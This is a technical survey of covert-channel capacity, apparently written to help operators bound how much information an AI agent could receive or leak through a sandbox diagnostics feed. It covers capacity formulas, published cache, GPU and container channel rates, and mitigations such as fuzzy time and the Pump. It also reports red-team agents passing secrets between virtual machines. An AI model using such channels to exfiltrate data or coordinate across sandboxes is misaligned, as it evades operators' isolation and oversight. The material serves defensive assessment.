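How much a busy machine slows a channel depends on how often the receiver gets a wrong reading. The simplest model is the binary symmetric channel, which carries a zero or a one and gets it wrong with probability *p* in either case. Its capacity is

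C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

| Error rate | Capacity in bits per reading |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.919 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 45% | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0 |

At a 10 per cent error rate, more than half the capacity remains. At 45 per cent, the receiver does only slightly better than guessing, but the capacity is still above zero. At that error rate, an agent that took a reading every ten seconds could receive fewer than three bits an hour, or about 62 bits a day, so a 128-bit encryption key would take about two days.

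Noise therefore closes this channel only when the error rate is exactly 50 per cent. An error rate of 90 per cent is no better for the defender than 10 per cent, because the receiver can reverse every reading. But noise can still greatly reduce the channel's capacity. Near 50 per cent, capacity is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between the error rate and 50 per cent, so raising the error rate from 45 to 47.5 per cent cuts capacity by about three-quarters.

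Moskowitz and Miller added noise to the timing channel with one-tick and two-tick replies by including random delays from other users' work. In the simpler version of their model, each exchange takes two ticks, so the capacity without noise is 0.5 bits per tick. According to their formula, the capacity is still about 0.22 bits per tick when the delays average one tick, which is the same as the difference the receiver is trying to detect. The capacity approaches zero only as the load grows without limit.

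The amount of noise also depends on what the receiver knows. Millen's 1987 paper describes a machine with two states and three users, in which any user's input flips the state and the receiver sees only the state. If the third user is equally likely to flip it an odd or even number of times, the receiver learns nothing about the sender, and the capacity is zero. If the receiver knows what the third user did, the capacity is a full bit per reading. Between these extremes, the capacity is 1 − H(q), where *q* is the probability that the inputs from everyone except the sender total an even number.

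If a feed shows figures for the whole machine, an agent may be able to use an event count to judge how busy its neighbours are, which would help it separate their share of the CPU figure from the share it is interested in. The assessor should count neighbours' activity as noise only if the agent cannot see it elsewhere.

Noise can also affect only one of the two symbols. Moskowitz and Kang analyse a database in which an update succeeds only if all users accept it. The sender can always make an update fail but cannot guarantee that it succeeds. With 13 other users who each reject 10 per cent of updates, the capacity is about 0.15 bits per attempt. These rejections also slow honest users, because an ordinary update needs nearly five attempts on average.

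Job failures are similar, since a job can make itself fail but cannot prevent a fault elsewhere from stopping it. *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) extends the model to outcomes that take different amounts of time, and says that a large class of covert channels has this form.

### Information in arrival times

A feed can also carry information in the timing of its events, even if the events are identical. The best-known analysis of this kind models a queue. The sender chooses when identical jobs arrive, a server processes them one at a time, and the receiver sees when each one leaves. The processing time varies from job to job, so the departure times are a noisy record of the arrival times.

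Anantharam and Verdú (1996), in *Bits through queues*, calculated how much information survives. For a given average service time, the capacity is lowest when service times are exponentially distributed, so that the time already spent on a job gives no clue to how much longer it will take. Even then, the capacity is 1/e nats (about 0.53 bits) per average service time. Telling the sender when each job leaves does not increase this capacity.

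If a service takes an average of ten seconds per job, the timing alone could therefore carry at least 0.053 bits per second. This is a lower limit on capacity, unlike the ceilings above, but it assumes that the sender has the queue to itself and that the receiver sees exact departure times. A server whose job times vary less can carry more. If every job took exactly the same time and no jobs had to wait, the gaps between departures would match the gaps between arrivals, and only the clock's precision would limit the rate.

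The timing of items can carry information in addition to their contents. Anantharam and Verdú (1994), in an earlier paper also called *Bits through queues*, showed that a queue handling one-bit packets has a capacity in bits per second higher than the number of packets it can handle per second. An assessor who counts only the contents of a feed can therefore underestimate its capacity.

Deliberate delays reduce the timing capacity but do not necessarily remove it. In *Robust Decoding for Timing Channels*, Sundaresan and Verdú (2000) studied a server that adds delays to disrupt covert messages. When service times are exponential, adding delays that average as long as the normal service time halves the achievable rate. Unlimited delays could stop the messages, but would also hold up legitimate traffic. They also showed that a receiver can achieve the rate Anantharam and Verdú found for the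 exponential case without knowing the distribution of service times.

### A ceiling for an imagined feed

If the imagined feed from the previous section shows processor use from 0.00 to 100.00 per cent, each reading has 10,001 possible values and can carry at most about 13.3 bits. If the agent gets a reading every 15 seconds, the feed can carry at most 0.89 bits per second. A job status with five values can carry at most 2.3 bits per reading, or 0.23 bits per second with a reading every ten seconds. Together, the two items could carry at most 1.12 bits per second, or about 500 bytes an hour.

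The table compares these with two richer items. When the feed reports the time of a status change, the table assumes one change in each ten-second interval. It also assumes that every log line has exactly 200 characters.

| Item | Possible readings | Interval | Bits per reading | Ceiling in bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU figure with two decimals | 10,001 | 15 s | 13.3 | 0.89 |
| Status with five values | 5 | 10 s | 2.3 | 0.23 |
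| The same status, with the time of its change to the millisecond | 50,000 | 10 s | 15.6 | 1.56 |
| Log line of 200 free characters | 95²⁰⁰ | 10 s | 1,314 | 131 |

Free text raises the ceiling so much because each extra character multiplies the number of possible messages by 95, the number of standard keyboard characters including the space. Each character therefore adds about 6.6 bits. One such log line every ten seconds has a ceiling more than 500 times that of the five-value status.

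Ordinary English carries less than this because some letters and combinations are much more common than others, but a ceiling has to allow for a job that can write any characters. Even a message with fixed wording can carry arbitrary characters if it includes a file name or web address that the job chose. A 20-character file name adds about 130 bits.

The timestamp has a smaller effect, but it still makes the status ceiling almost seven times as high. A change within a ten-second interval can have any of 10,000 millisecond timestamps, each combined with any of the five values. Removing the timestamp does not help if the feed sends each status as soon as it changes and the agent has a clock. Several changes in one interval would raise the ceiling further.

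The result also depends on how often the agent can get new readings. If it can get them more often than the documentation suggests, the assessor needs to use the shortest interval it can achieve. With a reading every five seconds, as in E2B's sample data, the CPU ceiling would be 2.66 bits per second. A missing reading counts as one more possible value if the job can cause it.

### Synchronization, combined channels and achieved rates

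All these estimates assume that synchronization adds no overhead. Wang and Lee (2005), in *Capacity estimation of non-synchronous covert channels*, argue that this overhead is not negligible and that covert channels are generally not synchronized. They found that reliable communication is still possible without any means of synchronizing, but less effective. Ignoring the overhead is more reasonable for a feed with timestamps and a fixed polling interval than for two programs with no shared timing reference.

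An agent can also read several items together. Gligor suggests estimating the combined rate by adding the separate rates, although the American criteria did not require this. The sum can be too high when items depend on each other. For example, Shieh describes an operation that checks three conditions in order and stops at the first failure. This operation has only four possible outcomes, so it carries at most two bits, whereas three independent yes-or-no results would carry three.

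Shieh also states that a combined channel cannot carry more than the sum of its parts, which is true of ceilings but not of the capacities of noisy channels. It holds for ceilings because the number of combined readings cannot exceed the product of the separate counts. For noisy channels, suppose one item shows the result of a random coin toss, and another shows whether the sender's bit matches it. Each item alone reveals nothing about the bit, so each has zero capacity, but together they reveal it completely. An assessor who tests noisy items one at a time and adds up the results could therefore miss a channel.

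The achievable rate may be far below the ceiling. To reach the CPU ceiling, a job would have to control the reported figure to the nearest hundredth of a per cent. With only ten levels that the agent could reliably tell apart, the rate would fall from 0.89 to 0.22 bits per second. Shieh notes that sending *n* bits in one reading of a counter can take up to 2ⁿ − 1 increases, so each extra bit roughly doubles that maximum. Exhausting some resources also slows the whole system so much that no information gets through within a second.

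In Shieh's experiments, other users' load and noise kept the measured maximum rates below the estimates. One way to show this uncertainty is to give a range. *Communication Model and Capacity Limits of Covert Channels Created by Software Activities* (Yilmaz, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, 2020) derives both upper and lower bounds on capacity. For a particular sandbox, measurements on a real machine can provide a lower figure to report alongside the upper bound.

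Capacity is also a long-run rate, so it can be misleading for short messages. Moskowitz and Kang describe a noiseless channel in which the first bit takes one tick and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Its capacity is zero because the waiting time grows so quickly, yet it can deliver four bits in 15 ticks. Capacity is also zero for another channel they mention, which delivers 100 bits in the first tick and only noise after that.

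In an interview with Muehlhauser, Millen said people really want to know whether someone can set up a recurring channel that yields a large or unlimited amount of information. He added that information in Shannon's sense may or may not be useful. Millen's question suits a database of patient records, but a short secret could escape before a long-run average meant anything. An assessor can therefore also calculate the total for one run. In five minutes, the imagined feed would give an agent 20 CPU readings, which could carry at most 266 bits. That is more than enough for a 128-bit key, though only a tiny part of most databases.

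## Rates measured through timing and resource usage

Experiments on real machines measure the rates people have achieved, rather than the most a feed could carry. Published rates range from 44 million bits per second, between programs on one graphics chip, to one bit per hour, between two desktop computers that sensed each other's heat. Much of the difference depends on what the receiver could measure and how often.

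A measured rate is a lower limit on a channel's capacity under the test conditions, since a better method might carry more. It applies only to a receiver with the same abilities as the one tested, and most receivers in these experiments could do things that the reader of a diagnostics feed cannot.

### Caches and the memory bus in a public cloud

Cloud providers often run several customers' virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, on one physical machine. These virtual machines cannot read each other's memory, but they may share a processor's caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data, and the memory bus, which connects the processor to main memory. Activity in one virtual machine can slow another's memory accesses, and a program in the slowed machine can detect this by timing its own accesses.

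The first rates measured in Amazon's cloud were very low. In *An Exploration of L2 Cache Covert Channels in Virtualized Environments*, Xu, Bailey and colleagues (2011) cite an earlier experiment by Ristenpart and colleagues that reached 0.2 bits per second through a cache, 0.006 through the memory bus and 0.0005 (about two bits an hour) through a hard disk. Xu and colleagues calculated that at 0.2 bits per second, a 1,743-byte private encryption key would take about 20 hours to leak, and the records lost in an average data breach would take more than a century. Ristenpart's team had not tried to make its channels fast, so Xu and colleagues looked at how much faster the cache channel could go.

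In *Whispers in the Hyper-space*, Wu, Xu and Wang reached 215 bits per second on their own machines, with about 5 per cent of the bits wrong. On Amazon's cloud, they averaged only 3.2 bits per second, with 9 per cent wrong. Amazon limited the two small virtual machines to 40 per cent of a processor's time and kept moving them between cores, and the channel worked only while both were on cores that shared a cache. Only about a tenth of the transmission time produced valid measurements. They modelled the result as a binary symmetric channel and, after accounting for the errors, estimated its capacity at 1.77 bits per second.

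Xu and colleagues concluded that such channels were practical only for small secrets, such as passwords and keys. A year later, in 2012, Wu and colleagues used the memory bus to send 108 bits per second on the same cloud, or more than a megabyte a day. Contention for the memory bus affects the whole machine, so the two virtual machines did not need to share a cache or even a processor. In the lab, the channel carried 747 bits per second with hardly any errors, even though the server was a newer type without a single shared memory bus.

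Short tests would have overstated this channel's sustainable rate. On Amazon's cloud, the first 12 to 15 transmissions averaged 344 bits per second, but errors later became too frequent to correct. Wu and colleagues think that both virtual machines had used up their scheduling priority. They restored reliable transmission by sending more slowly and adding error correction, which reduced the rate to 108 bits per second.

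In 2017, *Hello from the Other Side*, by Maurice, Weber and colleagues, reported an error-free channel of 362,000 bits per second between two virtual machines on Amazon's cloud. The channel used the last-level cache, which all of a processor's cores share, so the two machines could run on different cores. The paper also lists cache channels of up to about 4 million bits per second, but the fastest ones require the two programs to share memory, which most cloud environments do not allow.

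Maurice and colleagues also tested the assumption that a busy machine prevents such channels. In Xu and colleagues' lab, a third virtual machine running a busy website barely slowed the channel but raised its error rate to 28 per cent. Maurice and colleagues handled errors better and kept their channel error-free even when a third virtual machine was under extreme load. The rate fell by only a quarter, to 274,000 bits per second. However, they had to start the load after the sender and receiver had made contact, because an earlier start would have prevented that contact.

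By 2017, the best published rate on this cloud was almost two million times the rate in Ristenpart's experiment, largely because of better methods. An assessor who had treated the 2011 result as a limit would have underestimated the 2017 rate by a factor of 100,000.

### Co-residence and host-wide counters

All these channels require co-residence, which takes some effort to get on a public cloud. Wu and colleagues found two co-resident pairs in four groups of 40 virtual machines. An operator who runs many agent sandboxes on a few large servers may create co-residence unintentionally.

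The figures a sandbox shows can also reveal co-residence. In *ContainerLeaks* (2017), Gao, Gu and colleagues studied containers, which are lighter than virtual machines because they share the host's operating-system kernel. Linux gives each container its own view of some resources, but other parts of the kernel show every container the figures for the whole host. The team found these parts by comparing the figures shown inside a container with those shown on the host.

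Seventeen of the exposed items could identify a machine uniquely. One is a random identifier that the kernel generates when it starts, and another is the exact time since then. Two containers that see the same identifier are running on the same kernel. Figures that change over time can also reveal a shared machine. If two containers record the host's free memory every second for a minute and get the same 60 values, they are almost certainly on the same one. Gao and colleagues placed three of their own containers on one server of a commercial cloud "with trivial effort".

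They also checked five commercial container clouds, most recently in November 2016, and found most of the same items there. One provider showed customers only their own share of some resources. Providers have had time to close these leaks since then, but *Information Leakages of Docker Containers* (2023) still describes looser isolation of memory statistics in Docker, a widely used container system, and studies covert communication through those statistics.

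A container cannot write to the host's figures directly, but its workload changes the processor use, power draw and temperature that another container can read. Gao and colleagues point out that these figures could serve as covert channels. In 2018, the same team measured two such channels on a commercial container cloud. The host's free-memory figure carried up to 13.6 bits per second, and its list of file locks carried up to about 22,000 bits per second. Fewer than 2 per cent of the bits were wrong on either channel.

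### Heat between neighbouring computers

In *BitWhisper*, Guri (2015) measured a channel that needs no shared machine. One desktop computer ran a heavy enough workload to warm another up to 40 centimetres away, and the second computer read its own built-in temperature sensors. The channel carried one to eight bits per hour, so a 128-bit key would take at least 16 hours.

The sensors had a resolution of one degree, and ordinary monitoring software read them every two seconds, or 1,800 times an hour. The channel still carried at most eight bits an hour because computers warm up and cool down slowly. A program inside a virtual machine could also produce the heat, even though the host controls the processor. Guri tested desktop computers in offices, so the rates may not apply to servers in a data centre, where the spacing and cooling are different.

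### Measurements from 2026

The fastest recent rates come from graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) reports peaks of 20 million bits per second on NVIDIA's V100, 27 million on the newer A100 and 44 million on the even newer H100. Fewer than 1 per cent of the bits were wrong. The sender and receiver ran on the same chip and used all its processing units in parallel. The H100 has 132 of these units, so each carried about 333,000 bits per second, close to the rate Maurice and colleagues got from a processor cache.

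Separate GPUs in one server share the server's main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports a channel through this memory that carries 20 to 50 bits per second between two GPUs, with at most 2 per cent of the bits wrong. This is about a million times slower than the channel inside one GPU, but it can send a 128-bit key in a few seconds.

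New features in ordinary processors can also add channels. Some caches compress data to fit more in, and decompressing it adds a small delay. *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* (2026) reports using this delay to send 2.9 million bits per second, compared with 220,000 for an older cache technique under the same conditions. These rates exclude setup and calibration time.

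Workloads in stronger sandboxes can still share state. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) examines the page cache, where an operating system keeps recently read file data in memory. It covers gVisor and Kata, among others, which isolate workloads more strongly than ordinary containers do. In one Kata set-up, reading data took about 346,000 processor cycles if the other party had already read it and 626,000 if not. The paper concludes that stronger isolation mainly made the signal noisier without removing the shared state, and that all the environments tested still allowed reliable communication.

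OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes tests in which red-team agents (agents told to attack the company's defences) passed test secrets between virtual machines through shared hardware. According to the Chinese news report *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (机器之心, 2026), most of the channels were slow and hard to use, and most of the tests pointed the agents towards a channel or gave them a protocol.

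### What each receiver had to measure

The table lists the measurements in order of their highest rate. It gives results for both the lab and Amazon's cloud where these are separate.

| Year | Shared resource | What the receiver measured | Bits per second | Could a reader with only diagnostics measure this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Memory-access hardware inside one GPU | Delays in its own memory accesses | 20 to 44 million | No |
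| 2026 | Compressed last-level cache | Delays in its own memory accesses | 2.9 million | No |
| 2017 | Last-level cache | Delays in its own memory accesses | 362,000 (cloud) | No |
| 2018 | Host's list of file locks, visible in containers | Entries in the list | 5,150 to 22,000 (container cloud) | Yes, if the feed includes the list |
| 2012 | Memory bus | Delays in its own memory accesses | 747 (lab), 108 (cloud) | No |
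| 2011 | L2 cache | Delays in its own memory accesses | 215 (lab), 3.2 (cloud) | No |
| 2026 | Main memory shared by two GPUs | Delays in its own memory accesses | 20 to 50 | No |
| 2018 | Host's free memory, visible in containers | Value of the figure | 8.8 to 13.6 (container cloud) | Yes, if the feed includes the figure |
| 2015 | Heat between neighbouring computers | Temperature, to one degree, every two seconds | 0.0003 to 0.002 | Yes, if the feed includes temperature |

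In the six rows marked "No", the receiver was a program on the shared hardware with a fine clock. An agent that only reads a feed has no program there and can time events only by the feed's timestamps, which are much too coarse. Xu and colleagues assumed that a read takes 7 nanoseconds from the cache and 100 from main memory. That difference is less than a ten-thousandth of a millisecond, and OpenShell's log timestamps have a smallest step of one millisecond. The page-cache difference in the Kata test is larger, but it is still only about a tenth of a millisecond on a processor that runs three billion cycles a second.

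The answers change if the agent can submit code. Its job then runs on the shared machine and may have a fine-grained clock, so another workload could send the job information at rates like these. The feed's ceiling still limits how fast that information can reach the agent, but it does not limit two jobs that exchange information and act on it inside their sandboxes. An assessor worried about coordination between jobs therefore has to consider the fast rows even if the feed is very slow.

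In the other three rows, an agent does not need to run code on the shared machine if the feed supplies the readings. But the receivers that read the host's file locks and free memory ran inside containers and could check them at any time. An agent has to wait for the feed's next update, so it may not reach the same rates. Guri's receiver also got its readings at intervals, with a temperature reading every two seconds, which is more often than E2B's sample metrics arrive.

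### How averaging and polling lower the rate

The fast channels depend on the receiver detecting many brief changes one by one, but a resource figure combines all the changes in an interval into one number. Suppose a neighbouring program can be either busy or idle in each millisecond. A receiver that could detect each of these states would get 5,000 bits in five seconds. A feed that reports average processor use every five seconds shows only how many of those 5,000 milliseconds were busy. That number has 5,001 possible values, so it carries at most 12.3 bits. The average loses the order of the busy and idle periods, which contained nearly all the information.

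Other figures are snapshots. If a feed shows the memory in use at each reading, the agent misses any rise and fall between two readings.

A running total, such as the number of events or the energy used so far, loses less information. The agent can subtract one reading from the next to get the change between them, so it does not miss a short burst, though it cannot tell when in the interval the burst occurred.

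The experiment with two GPUs shows that a receiver makes errors when it has too few readings for each bit. The receiver could take about 800 readings per second, but the sender's activity slowed it to about 340. At 20 bits per second, it had about 17 readings for each bit, and a 512-bit test message arrived without errors. At 100 bits per second, it had about three readings for each bit, and 9 per cent of the bits were wrong.

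A feed that updates every five seconds supplies 1,700 times fewer readings than that receiver had. The feed's format and polling interval give a sounder limit on its capacity than dividing the published rate by 1,700, because the feed reports a different quantity and each reading may have thousands of possible values.

Averaging over a long interval can also help the receiver. Random bursts of activity from other programs partly cancel out, so an average may indicate a sustained change more reliably than a single quick measurement, though the agent gets fewer readings.

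### Resource figures that reflect other workloads

The host-wide figures that Gao and colleagues found inside containers include

- processor use and average load
- free memory
- disk activity
- counts of interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop to deal with an event
- energy use, in microjoules
- the temperature of each processor core.

In Gao and colleagues' test on a commercial cloud, a container running heavy calculations on four cores added about 40 watts to the server's power draw. Anyone who could read the power figure could have noticed another container on the server starting work on that scale.

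Figures that cover only the agent's own sandbox reveal much less about neighbours than figures for the whole machine, although they still carry information from the agent's own job. Documentation may not make clear which kind a figure is. An operator can check by comparing the value inside the sandbox with the value on the host, as Gao and colleagues did. If the two match while other workloads are running, the figure covers the whole machine.

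A job's duration is harder to classify because it belongs to one sandbox but depends on activity in others. Competition for the processor, caches or memory slows the job, as in Lampson's example of system load, so its start and end times can reflect other workloads even when each sandbox has separate counters. Polling less often does not hide this if the feed includes both times.

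## How much bandwidth past mitigations removed

Mitigations for covert channels either blur or delay what the receiver observes, or separate the shared resource so that one program's activity no longer affects another's. Since the early 1990s, researchers have measured or calculated the residual bandwidth, the rate at which a channel can still carry data after a mitigation is in place. Several mitigations cut this rate a hundredfold or more while reducing performance by a few per cent, but most of those figures are for channels between programs that share a machine, not for channels read through diagnostics.

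### Fuzzy time on the VAX security kernel

Hu of Digital Equipment Corporation described fuzzy time in 1991. Digital was building the VAX security kernel, which ran several virtual machines on one computer and isolated them from each other. The computer's processors shared a memory bus, and contention for it created a channel like the one later measured in Amazon's cloud. The VAX channel could carry more than 1,000 bits per second.

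The receiver in a timing channel needs a clock, so Hu's remedy was "making all clocks available to a process noisy". This covered more than the system's displayed time, because any regular event can serve as a clock. According to Gray's 1993 analysis, *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, the kernel held back all such events, including timer signals and notices that a disk operation had finished. It delivered them together at the next tick of a clock that ticked at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. It also rounded the displayed time to the nearest tenth of a second.

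According to Gray, the fuzzy clocks limited the receiver to about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000 or more. Because each processor had its own fuzzy clock, the sender also could not tell when the receiver's next reading would come, which made it hard for the two to stay synchronized.

A sender could try to make up for the slower clock by using more possible values in each reading, but Hu noted that this raises the rate only logarithmically, while slowing the clock lowers it linearly. Similarly, doubling the polling interval of a diagnostics feed halves its maximum rate, but halving the number of possible values removes only one bit from each reading.

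Hu reported that the bus channel carried less than ten bits per second under fuzzy time, at least a hundredfold reduction. According to Gray, Digital's team got this figure by building one sender and one receiver and timing them on the real system. Like any measured rate, it is only a lower limit on the channel's capacity.

Gray tried to calculate the channel's capacity and gave up, as Hu had, because the sender has too many options to compare. Even a sender that makes only one yes-or-no choice per millisecond has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences in a tenth of a second.

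Trostle (1993) instead analysed a simplified model of a fuzzy-time system and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second at the VAX kernel's setting, or about one bit per 20-millisecond interval. This prediction is weaker evidence than a measurement, and the channel may not involve the bus. But it is five times Hu's figure, so an assessor should not treat ten bits per second as a safe limit for fuzzy time. Trostle also proposed several further countermeasures, including a redesigned scheduler.

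Fuzzy time used 5 to 6 per cent of processor time in benchmarks with several programs running. Gray objects that this figure covers throughput, not waiting time. Every disk request waits for a tick, and the reply waits for another, which could slow a database considerably. Programs also lose access to accurate time, so the method does not suit real-time control.

The kernel also needed more than 1,400 random bits per second, and its designers accepted a weaker random number generator to get them. Anyone who can predict the random intervals, or work them out later, can undo much of the protection.

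### A bus partitioned part of the time

Gray proposed an alternative called probabilistic partitioning. Every 10 milliseconds, the system uses a random bit to choose between a secure and an insecure mode. In secure mode, each processor can use the bus only in its own fixed time slots, even if other slots are idle, so the channel carries nothing. In insecure mode, the processors compete for the bus as usual.

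Unlike fuzzy time, this design allows the channel's capacity to be calculated exactly. If the receiver can distinguish 100 levels of bus traffic, the capacity is a little under 700 bits per second when the bus is always in insecure mode, and it falls almost linearly as the share of time in secure mode rises. To keep the capacity below ten bits per second, the bus would have to be in secure mode about 98.5 per cent of the time. On a machine with four processors, a processor that needed the bus while the others were idle could then use only about 26 per cent of it.

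Gray did not build the system, so these figures are calculated. Probabilistic partitioning needs special bus hardware and affects only the bus channel, while fuzzy time runs in software and slows every channel whose receiver depends on a clock. But partitioning can close the bus channel completely if the operator accepts the full loss of performance, and Gray could not tell whether fuzzy time could close it too.

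### Coarser clocks in clouds and browsers

In *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen*, Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011) studied fuzzy time for Xen, software that runs many virtual machines on one computer. They wanted to weaken a malicious virtual machine's ability to receive a signal through shared hardware, without requiring anyone to rewrite the sensitive programs that emit it. They point out that common x86 processors make this harder by supplying a very precise clock, a counter of processor cycles.

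Browser makers tried to limit timing attacks by lowering the resolution of the clocks that web pages can read. This fell well short, because pages could use other browser features as clocks and could still use a coarse clock to measure intervals shorter than its step.

Reducing bandwidth is harder for a diagnostics feed. The VAX kernel controlled every event that reached a program, but a sandbox operator may have no control over the agent's own clock, so coarser timestamps alone may not reduce bandwidth much.

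### The Pump

The US Naval Research Laboratory worked on a problem that closely resembles a diagnostics feed. A low-security system sends messages to a high-security system, and nothing secret may flow back. The low system needs an acknowledgement of each message to determine whether to resend it. But if the high system controls when the acknowledgements go out, it can pass information through their timing.

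*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) proposed placing a trusted device, the Pump, between the low and high systems. The Pump stores each message from the low system in a buffer and acknowledges it, and the high system collects messages at its own pace. While the buffer has room, the high system does not directly affect the acknowledgements. When the buffer is full, the low system has to wait until the high system removes a message, and the timing channel reappears.

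The Pump is designed to keep the buffer from filling. It calculates the high system's average response time over its last *m* messages, then adds random delays so that the low system waits about as long on average. The high system can still shift this average by responding slowly, but each response makes up only 1/*m* of it.

The random delays follow an exponential distribution, which has no maximum. If they had a maximum, any acknowledgement that took longer would prove that the high system had delayed it.

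Kang and Moskowitz calculate that if an acknowledgement takes a fixed time O and the buffer holds *n* messages, the capacity is at most 1/O without the random delays and 1/(*n*O) with them. For a 10-millisecond acknowledgement and a 100-message buffer, the limit falls from 100 bits per second to 1.

These are bounds, not measurements, and the proof of the second is incomplete. Kang and Moskowitz consider three ways the two systems might cooperate. For the third, they call a full analysis "quite complicated" and say they "feel" the bound still holds. Later researchers derived another upper bound by modelling the Pump as a communication system with feedback.

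Kang and Moskowitz expected almost no loss of performance in honest use, because over time the low system cannot send messages faster than the high system accepts them anyway, but they had not yet tested this in simulations. If the high system slows down to signal, it delays its own messages and slows the channel too.

In the Pump's terms, a diagnostics-only sandbox is the high system, the agent is the low system, and a job's completion event is an acknowledgement. But the Pump limits only the information that passes through timing. Its acknowledgements indicate only whether a message arrived, and the capacity analysis assumes that every acknowledgement is positive. A feed with several job statuses and error codes carries additional information that the Pump's bound does not count.

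### Predictive mitigation

The Pump works on one kind of traffic between two systems. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a more general device, a timing mitigator, that can delay the outputs of any program or system without knowledge of its internal workings.

The mitigator predicts when outputs will be ready and releases them on that schedule, holding any that are ready early. If nothing is ready at a scheduled time, the prediction has failed, and the mitigator moves to a slower schedule. The receiver can predict the timing of every output that arrives on schedule, so it learns from timing only when a prediction fails.

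Askarov and colleagues show that mitigators of this kind can keep the leak below any chosen bound, but doing so reduces performance. The bound grows slowly because failed predictions lengthen the interval between outputs. Suppose the first schedule releases one output per second, and the interval doubles after every failed prediction. At most 16 predictions can then fail in the first day. Each failure can occur at any of 86,400 seconds, so it conveys at most 16.4 bits, and the timing can carry at most about 260 bits that day.

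After two days, the total is still below 300 bits because only one more prediction can fail. By comparison, outputs sent once per second, each at a freely chosen millisecond, could carry about 860,000 bits a day through timing alone.

An operator who wants to protect short secrets needs a tighter limit, because 260 bits is still enough for two 128-bit keys. In the example, a job that caused all 16 failures would also slow the feed to one release every 18 hours. A harmless job that often runs late would cause the same delays, so the method works best when running times are fairly predictable.

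Zhang, Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems*, improved the predictions by basing them on any public information instead of past outputs alone. In a sandbox, this could include the length of the program the agent submitted, which the agent already knows. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the total leak then grows in the long run only with the logarithm of the running time, rather than roughly with the square of the logarithm, as in the example above. They applied the method to web applications and found it effective in practice.

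These bounds, like the Pump's, cover only the timing of outputs. If an output is a free-text log line, the mitigator delivers the text unchanged.

### Fixed reply times and replicated machines

In *The Last Mile*, Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014) tested a simpler kind of delay on a working server. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, took slightly different times to reject two kinds of altered message. Someone timing the server's replies from an adjacent machine could almost always tell which kind it had received.

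OpenSSL's developers had already changed the code in a way that was meant to make it always take the same time. An observer of the new version could still guess correctly 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Cock and colleagues kept the old code and made the operating system hold each reply until a set time, which reduced correct guesses to 57 per cent. They could not find the cause of the remaining difference.

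Holding the replies added 1.7 per cent to the processor's load, compared with 10 per cent for the developers' change, and replies came 6 per cent sooner than with that change. But the server dropped messages that arrived while it was waiting, and began to lose them at 1,400 per second, while the unprotected version began to lose them at 3,000. This was an extreme case, since the test server did no other work. Using the waiting time to run a second thread restored most of the throughput but reopened the leak, because differences in reply time became differences in throughput.

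In the same experiment, an observer using a cloud server in Oregon, 12,000 kilometres from the unprotected server in Sydney, could still guess correctly 63 per cent of the time after a single reply. An operator therefore cannot rely on distance and ordinary network delays to hide a job's timing from a remote agent.

StopWatch (Li, Gao and Reiter, 2013) is designed to limit how much neighbours can affect a program's visible timing. According to *Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2019), it runs three copies of a system and makes each event visible at the median of the times the copies determine. If the copies would report an event at 40, 41 and 43 milliseconds, the outside world sees it at 41. If a neighbour delays the third copy to 90 milliseconds, the median is still 41. If the neighbour delays the first copy instead, the median rises only to 43.

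StopWatch works only if no neighbour can slow two of its three copies, so the copies need to run on machines with different neighbours. Ge and colleagues call StopWatch effective but say it has a heavy performance penalty. Just running three copies roughly triples the computing.

StopWatch would make a job's duration in a diagnostics feed reveal less about what its neighbours are doing, but it would not stop the job from sending information to its own agent. All three copies run the same program on the same data, so a deliberate delay in the program appears in all of them and remains in the median.

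### Partitioned caches on seL4

Cock and colleagues also measured how well an operating system can keep two programs apart on one machine. They used seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs that it has no storage channels, though the proofs do not cover timing. The tested channel ran through the L2 cache, between two programs that took turns on the same processor core.

One measure, cache colouring, gives each program its own part of the cache. The address of a piece of data determines which part of the cache can hold it, so the operating system can separate two programs by giving them areas of memory that map to different parts. The operating system also empties the small caches that it cannot divide this way whenever it switches between programs.

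The other measure, instruction-based scheduling, stops a program from using the switches between programs as a clock. An operating system normally lets each program run for a fixed time, so a program can tell how fast it is running from how much work it does in each turn. Instruction-based scheduling instead switches programs after a fixed number of instructions, so a program slowed by the cache still does the same amount of work in each turn. This helps only if the receiver has no other clock.

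The table gives the rates in bits per second on six processors.

| Processor and release year | No measure | Instruction-based scheduling | Cache colouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| iMX.31 (2005) | 1,400 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| E6550 (2007) | 1,500 | 9.5 | 76 |
| DM3730 (2010) | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| AM3358 (2011) | 1,600 | 0.6 | 5 |
| iMX.6 (2011) | 2,100 | – | 12 |
| Exynos4412 (2012) | 2,400 | 400 | 27 |

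Both measures worked well on the simpler processors but much less well on the more complex ones. On the Exynos4412, the signal to switch programs arrived slightly late, and the delay depended on how much of the cache the other program had used. This left a channel of 400 bits per second.

Cache colouring left a channel of 27 bits per second on the same processor. Part of this came from another shared component, a small table that the processor uses to translate memory addresses. Emptying that table at each switch reduced the rate only to 25 bits per second, and the team could not find the remaining source. At 25 bits per second, a 1,024-bit key would leak in about 41 seconds.

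Even these low figures depend on what the receiver measures. On the AM3358 with colouring in place, the usual measurement gave five bits per second, but another gave 2,900. The team also found a new channel of 1,100 bits per second through the processor's cycle counter, whose readings vary with other programs' activity. They say that giving each program a virtual counter would close it.

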